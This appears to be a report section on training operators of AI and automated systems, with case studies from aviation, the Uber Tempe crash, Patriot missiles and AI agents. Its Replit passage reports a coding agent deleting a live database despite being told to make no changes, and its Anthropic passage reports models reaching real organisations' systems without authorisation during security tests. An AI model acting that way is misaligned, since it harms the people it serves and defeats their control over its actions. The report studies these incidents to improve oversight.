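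| The system begins to order tests itself | Very likely, unless the first assessment covered this | Practice on whole cases, including how to cancel an order |

The supplier's instructions for a high-risk system must describe the changes the supplier had planned at the first assessment. From this description, the hospital can see which updates may arrive without a new assessment and plan its training around them.

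Under Article 26, the hospital would first choose its overseers. A junior doctor on the night shift qualifies only if she may reject the assistant's diagnosis without waiting for a consultant and has enough time to look at the scan herself. The hospital must also follow the supplier's instructions and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authority. Doctors who will use the assistant need to know whom to call in that case.

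People other than the doctors who use the assistant may also need a briefing. Schnurr describes an imaginary hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score affects a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that warns ward staff when a patient gets worse. The supplier recalibrates the first system on more recent patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarm uses looser limits for patients with a low risk score, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

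If the recalibrated system moves 30 elderly patients a month from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, the ward alarm will alert nurses to those patients later than before. The delay may be right for the patients, but the nurses will have received no notice of it, because their own system has not changed. Before an upgrade, the hospital should therefore trace where the assistant's output goes, test the systems that receive it and brief the staff who rely on those systems.

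The hospital also needs evidence that its training worked. A certificate from a general course would be weak evidence. A better record would list each overseer's name, the version of the AI system she was tested on, the wrong diagnoses she caught and the correct ones she rejected. No law discussed here requires such a record, but it would help the hospital show that its overseers had the necessary competence.

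An American hospital would start with the manufacturer's change control plan. The hospital should ask whether the plan covers the stronger version and which patient groups the manufacturer tested that version on, then run its own trial. A hospital in Singapore could use the framework for agents, because the new version orders tests on its own.

### The dispute over general literacy duties

The Omnibus changed Article 4 after a disagreement about whether the law should require AI literacy. Supporters of the requirement want a minimum for every deployer. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus welcomed the decision to keep the duty in a more pragmatic form instead of deleting it. KI-Campus is a German platform for AI courses, so it benefits when employers have to provide them.

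The supporters have a good point about coverage. Until December 2027, Article 4 is the only one of the three EU articles that a deployer has to follow. After that, it will still be the only one that applies to the accounting firm, even though the firm's AI agent can send a large payment to the wrong account. If Parliament and the Council had deleted the duty, the AI Act would not have required the firm to do anything to prepare its bookkeepers.

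Critics object that the duty is costly and vague. Parliament and the Council accepted the first objection, explaining in the Omnibus that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller companies. They also argue that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not the law imposes penalties.

The amendment reduces the burden but makes the second objection stronger. When the law required a sufficient level of literacy, an inspector could ask whether staff had reached it. Now a firm can reply that it took measures and did not have to guarantee the result. Those measures might amount to showing everyone the same twenty slides once a year and filing the attendance list. The duty to consider people's knowledge and the context of use still gives an inspector some grounds to object, especially if the slides do not mention the system that staff use.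 How much this matters will depend on the Commission's examples. If they are mainly introductory videos, many firms will probably offer nothing more.

Neither side has good evidence about safety. The experiments on general courses had mixed results, and none tested the effect of a legal duty. A minimum duty may still be worthwhile if it gets firms to think about training when they would otherwise do nothing. But it could do some harm if managers treat a completed course as enough reason to let people work alone.

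Article 4 lets firms choose training that works better than slides. An accounting firm could start with half an hour on how AI systems fail in general, then hold the half-day session on its own system's errors and record the test results with the system's version number. Training three bookkeepers this way would take about 13 hours of staff time per upgrade. It would prepare them for the system they use, and the firm could show an inspector test results as well as an attendance list.

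## Investigating failures of onboarding

An *onboarding failure* is harm or poor performance that preparing the operator adequately would probably have prevented. Investigators have looked for such failures by comparing accident rates, examining individual accidents and reviewing a system's history. The best-documented cases come from aviation, test driving and the military, and poor training does not fully explain any of them. There is less evidence on recent AI incidents, and most of it comes from the companies involved.

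### A test for onboarding failures

An investigator can ask whether a well-prepared operator with the same screen, time and authority would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose the accounting firm's AI system pays $40,000 to a fraudster who sent a letter with new bank details. The bookkeeper had 90 seconds to stop the payment and did not. If a colleague who had practised checking bank details would probably have stopped it, this is an onboarding failure.

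If the screen did not show the account number, preparation would not have helped, and the fault is in the interface. If the bookkeeper noticed the new number but could not stop a payment without her manager's permission, the fault is in the organisation. The AI model also made a mistake by treating the letter as genuine, but onboarding may still have failed, since the firm employs the bookkeeper partly to catch the model's mistakes.

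A large firm can test this by hiding the fraudulent invoice among ordinary ones and giving them to 20 colleagues who have not heard about the incident. The colleagues use the same screen and have the same 90 seconds. Only ten of them have practised checking bank details.

| Prepared colleagues who stop the payment | Unprepared colleagues who stop it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Onboarding failure |
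| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Something other than preparation, such as distraction or overwork that day |
| 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The screen, the time limit or the operator's authority |

A difference as large as nine against three would rarely arise by chance, but six against four easily could. People may also do better in a test than in their ordinary work. A small firm has to rely on judgement instead.

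### Comparing accident rates: digital cockpits

In the early 2000s, manufacturers of light aircraft replaced the round dials in the cockpit with computer screens. By 2006, more than 90 per cent of new piston-engined light aircraft had these screens. They gave pilots much more information, but could also fail in unfamiliar ways.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, tested whether the change had made flying safer by comparing aeroplanes of the same makes and models, built between 2002 and 2006, with and without digital cockpits. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA, summarises the results. In the table, the fleet size comes from AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) and the accident figures come from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*. The last two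 rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Digital cockpit | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002 to 2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aeroplanes | 7.1 | 8.1 |

Accidents in digital aeroplanes were about twice as likely to be fatal, yet digital aeroplanes had slightly fewer fatal accidents per aeroplane. They also flew fewer hours a year, and their fatal accident rate per flight hour was higher in both 2006 and 2007, although AeroSafety World notes that these rates are based on small numbers. A deployer that compares errors before and after an AI upgrade can likewise reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it counts errors per operator or per task.

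The two groups of aeroplanes were also used differently. Flying schools used more of the conventional ones, whose accidents often happened at low speed during take-off or landing. Digital aeroplanes made longer trips and spent more time in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. According to Aviation Safety, an association of aircraft manufacturers objected that the study did not necessarily compare similar operations. It also pointed out that the study did not determine whether the cockpit had contributed to any accident.

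The data cannot show whether pilots were poorly prepared. The pilots in the digital group's accidents had more flying experience and higher qualifications. But AeroSafety World explains that the records gave their hours in each model of aeroplane without separating hours flown with digital displays from hours flown with dials. A pilot with 500 hours in a model might have flown nearly all of them with dials.

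The NTSB nevertheless recommended training on each type of display, largely because of individual accidents and a review of existing courses. In 2007, a blocked air intake caused one pilot to lose his airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings. With conventional dials, he would have lost only the airspeed reading. The display showed that a computer had failed, but not why or whether he could fix it in flight. He could have prepared for this only if somebody had told him it could happen, so the NTSB also asked the FAA to require manufacturers to describe such failures in their manuals.

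A later analysis of accidents from 2001 to 2010 found similar overall safety records for the two types of cockpit. According to AVweb's *No Safety Advantage To Glass Panels*, aeroplanes with digital cockpits may have had more accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings. The researchers listed training for the new cockpit as one possible reason but lacked the data to confirm it. According to an editor's note on AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety*, the pilots' association that published the analysis has since taken it down, so it deserves less weight.

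A deployer can use accident rates to decide where to look after an upgrade, but it has to examine individual cases to find out why a particular operator failed.

### Investigating one accident: the Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data, video, phone records and interviews.

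The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergencies like this one to the operator. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

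This crash does not meet the test for an onboarding failure. A more attentive operator could have prevented the death, but this operator had been prepared for the job. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks, covered the system's limitations and the ban on phones, and included practice with motorised dummies that crossed the road. The operator had finished the course and had since driven this route 73 times with the system in control. The NTSB concluded that her experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

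A fairer comparison is with other people who had the same training and job. Uber rarely reviewed the video from inside its cars, yet it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB also cites research showing that people notice fewer failures when automation rarely fails, so even a trained operator may relax.

Supervision was weak too. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Investigators found no evidence that the company had reviewed any video of this operator before the crash. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency as contributing factors. In this report's terms, the Tempe crash was mainly a failure of supervision and design, though the operator's decision to watch a show also contributed.

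The investigation also considered what would have happened if one part of the situation had been different.

| Change | Estimated result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | Crash probably avoided or less severe | NTSB calculation |
| The car's factory-fitted automatic braking left on | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 simulations, and impact below 10 mph in the other three | Simulation by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, which assumed ideal sensors |
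| Uber's software from six months later | Crash avoided | Simulation by Uber |
| A second operator in the car | Lower risk, with no figure | NTSB judgement |

Volvo and Uber both had an interest in showing that their technology could have prevented the crash, although independent tests of Volvo's braking gave similar results. The table shows why an investigator should keep looking after finding one change that would have helped. If Uber had looked only at the operator, it might have replaced her and left the braking off.

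When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept the car's factory automatic braking on. A camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to the driver's supervisor. Uber also expanded its training on distraction and emergencies. Because it made these changes together, and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, we can't tell from its later record how much the training helped.

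### Reviewing a system's history: Patriot missile crews

Some causes arise years before an accident, and an investigation that covers only the last few minutes will miss them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces two friendly-fire incidents back through the history of the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years when he wrote it.

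In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if a person authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18.

After the Tornado incident, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer in charge of several units ordered the launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F-18.

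According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An officer who had practised with the new arrangement would probably have remembered what the order would do, so the incident was at least partly an onboarding failure. He needed practice on what had just changed more than he needed a longer basic course. Operators of an AI agent need the same kind of practice when the deployer changes the agent's permissions but keeps the same model.

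Hawley finds the deeper causes in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army became overconfident about Patriot. It used less experienced crews and trained them less. The training relied on rote drills, and crews learned to trust the system without question. In both incidents they followed their training. More training of this kind might have made them even less likely to question a false track.

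An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this an example of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The board knew the target was an F-18 and could pick out the signs that pointed to one, while the officer had to find those signs among everything else on his screen. A firm that replays an incident should therefore use colleagues who do not know how it ended.

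Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he has a reason to see them as confirming his views. He also has no comparison with better-trained crews. But the Army's own board criticised the rote drills, so the case does not rest only on his opinion.

The Army later added checks before a unit can fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happen in tests, particularly when crews face situations they have not practised.

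### Replit: an agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, said he had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. He seems to have assumed that the agent would obey, but it still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases.

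These are the two parties' own accounts, so any conclusion is tentative. A well-prepared operator would have known that an instruction doesn't restrict an agent's access the way a permission setting does. If the product gave him a practical way to keep the agent away from live data, better preparation would probably have prevented the loss. Otherwise, preparation could only have taught him not to use the agent on a live database.

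Replit's change protects customers whether or not they know about this risk. Many people who use such agents have no employer to train them, so the supplier's default settings have to do much of what onboarding does in a firm.

### Anthropic: security tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that three of its AI models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had reached the internet while working with a test environment that belonged to another company. The tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments (Paganini, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, 2026), but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

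The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not start looking for such incidents until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic found all three within a day. So the evidence had been in Anthropic's records, but nobody had searched them for this kind of failure.

Reading a few records at random would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Reading a random 1 per cent of the runs would have given about a 6 per cent chance of finding any of them (1 − 0.99^6). A 95 per cent chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs. Searching the records for signs of internet access was far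 more practical, and so was testing the isolation before the first run.

The incidents therefore look more like a failure of procedure than of training. They would also be an onboarding failure if the staff who started the tests had the authority and means to check the isolation but did not know they should. If only the outside company could check it, preparing Anthropic's staff better would have helped only by leading them to ask for proof. The models' behaviour was a separate problem. Paganini reports that the three models acted differently once there were signs that the targets were real, so the choice of model affected what happened after the isolation failed.

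Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it discovered the possible internet access and told the affected organisations and its testing partner four days later. It also tightened its controls on testing and monitoring. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports organisational changes and a temporary halt to training. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own report.

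Mexico Business News quotes Anthropic as saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Other firms that share a system with a supplier could do the same. If each company fixes only its own part of the fault, both may leave the connection between their systems unchecked.

### Whether "inadequate training" blames operators for bad design

Critics argue that organisations blame training because retraining an operator is cheaper than redesigning a product. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that a system's opacity and its failures in unfamiliar conditions are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It adds that once a system is in service, its design largely determines how well anyone can oversee it. Training cannot give operators more time than the system allows, and the paper calls on Congress to require at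 least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence.

The criticism fits several of the cases here, including the 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Hawley goes further and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job. If he is right, there is no well-prepared operator to use in the test for some systems, and a deployer should change the system or the job instead.

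Design and training can both be causes of the same accident. If the Patriot had required confirmation before firing, the officer's mistake about its mode might have done no harm. If he had remembered the mode, he would probably have given a different order. Either change might have saved the F-18, so it makes little sense to argue over whether the accident was 60 per cent design and 40 per cent training.

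A firm can use this when it chooses what to fix. Suppose it reviews 20 wrong payments and judges that a better screen would have prevented 14 of them and better training 12. These figures add up to more than 20 because they both include nine payments that either fix alone would have prevented. If the firm improves only the screen, six of the errors remain. If it improves both, three remain (20 − 14 − 12 + 9). It can then compare the cost of training with the three extra errors that training would prevent.

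Training also matters during a redesign, which usually gives operators something new to learn. But the criticism is right that the burden of proof should lie with an organisation that names inadequate training as the only cause. It should be able to show that well-prepared people succeed with the same screen, time and authority. If it cannot, the next operator may make the same mistake even after retraining.

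### What to record after an incident

Investigators can apply the test only if someone has recorded what the operator knew and had practised. The digital-cockpit study had no data on the pilots' experience with each display. The OECD entry on the Anthropic case gives the cause and consequences but doesn't say who ran the tests, what training they had or how recently the models had changed. Sometimes there is no record at all. The NTSB found several malfunctions in digital cockpits that nobody had been required to report.

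The list below is a proposal based on these gaps, and nobody has tested it. A firm could fit it on one page.

| Field | Example from the accounting firm |
|---|---|
| System, version and last change | Version 4; new permission to make payments nine days ago |
| Experience | 10,000 entries on the old version, 60 on this one |
| Training | Half-day session on version 3; caught 18 of 20 planted errors; no practice with payments |
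| What the operator could see | New account number shown in small type, without a warning |
| Time and workload | 90 seconds to stop the payment; 40 other requests that hour |
| Authority | Could stop payments below $10,000 without her manager |
| What the operator expected | Thought that the system compared new bank details with old ones |

In this example, the bookkeeper was experienced and had passed her test, but her training covered a version of the system that could not make payments. A form that recorded only whether she had been trained would not have revealed this problem. Better training would not have been enough, though, because she could not have stopped a $40,000 payment on her own.

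The firm should ask the operator as soon as possible what she expected, before she hears other people's explanations. It should also check her answers against the system's logs. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the NTSB found that the tablet's data did not support this.

Operators will be less open if the firm uses the form to punish them. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A firm cannot offer the same legal protection, but it can keep the form out of performance reviews and handle deliberate misconduct separately.

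A count of wrong payments, like the FAA's count of Robinson helicopter accidents, is hard to interpret without records of work that went well. Suppose operators with less than a month on the current version made six of ten wrong payments. If they handled 60 per cent of all payments, their inexperience made no visible difference. If they handled only 15 per cent, their error rate was about 8.5 times that of their colleagues. The firm can estimate their share by recording the version, experience and training fields for a random sample of correct payments each month.
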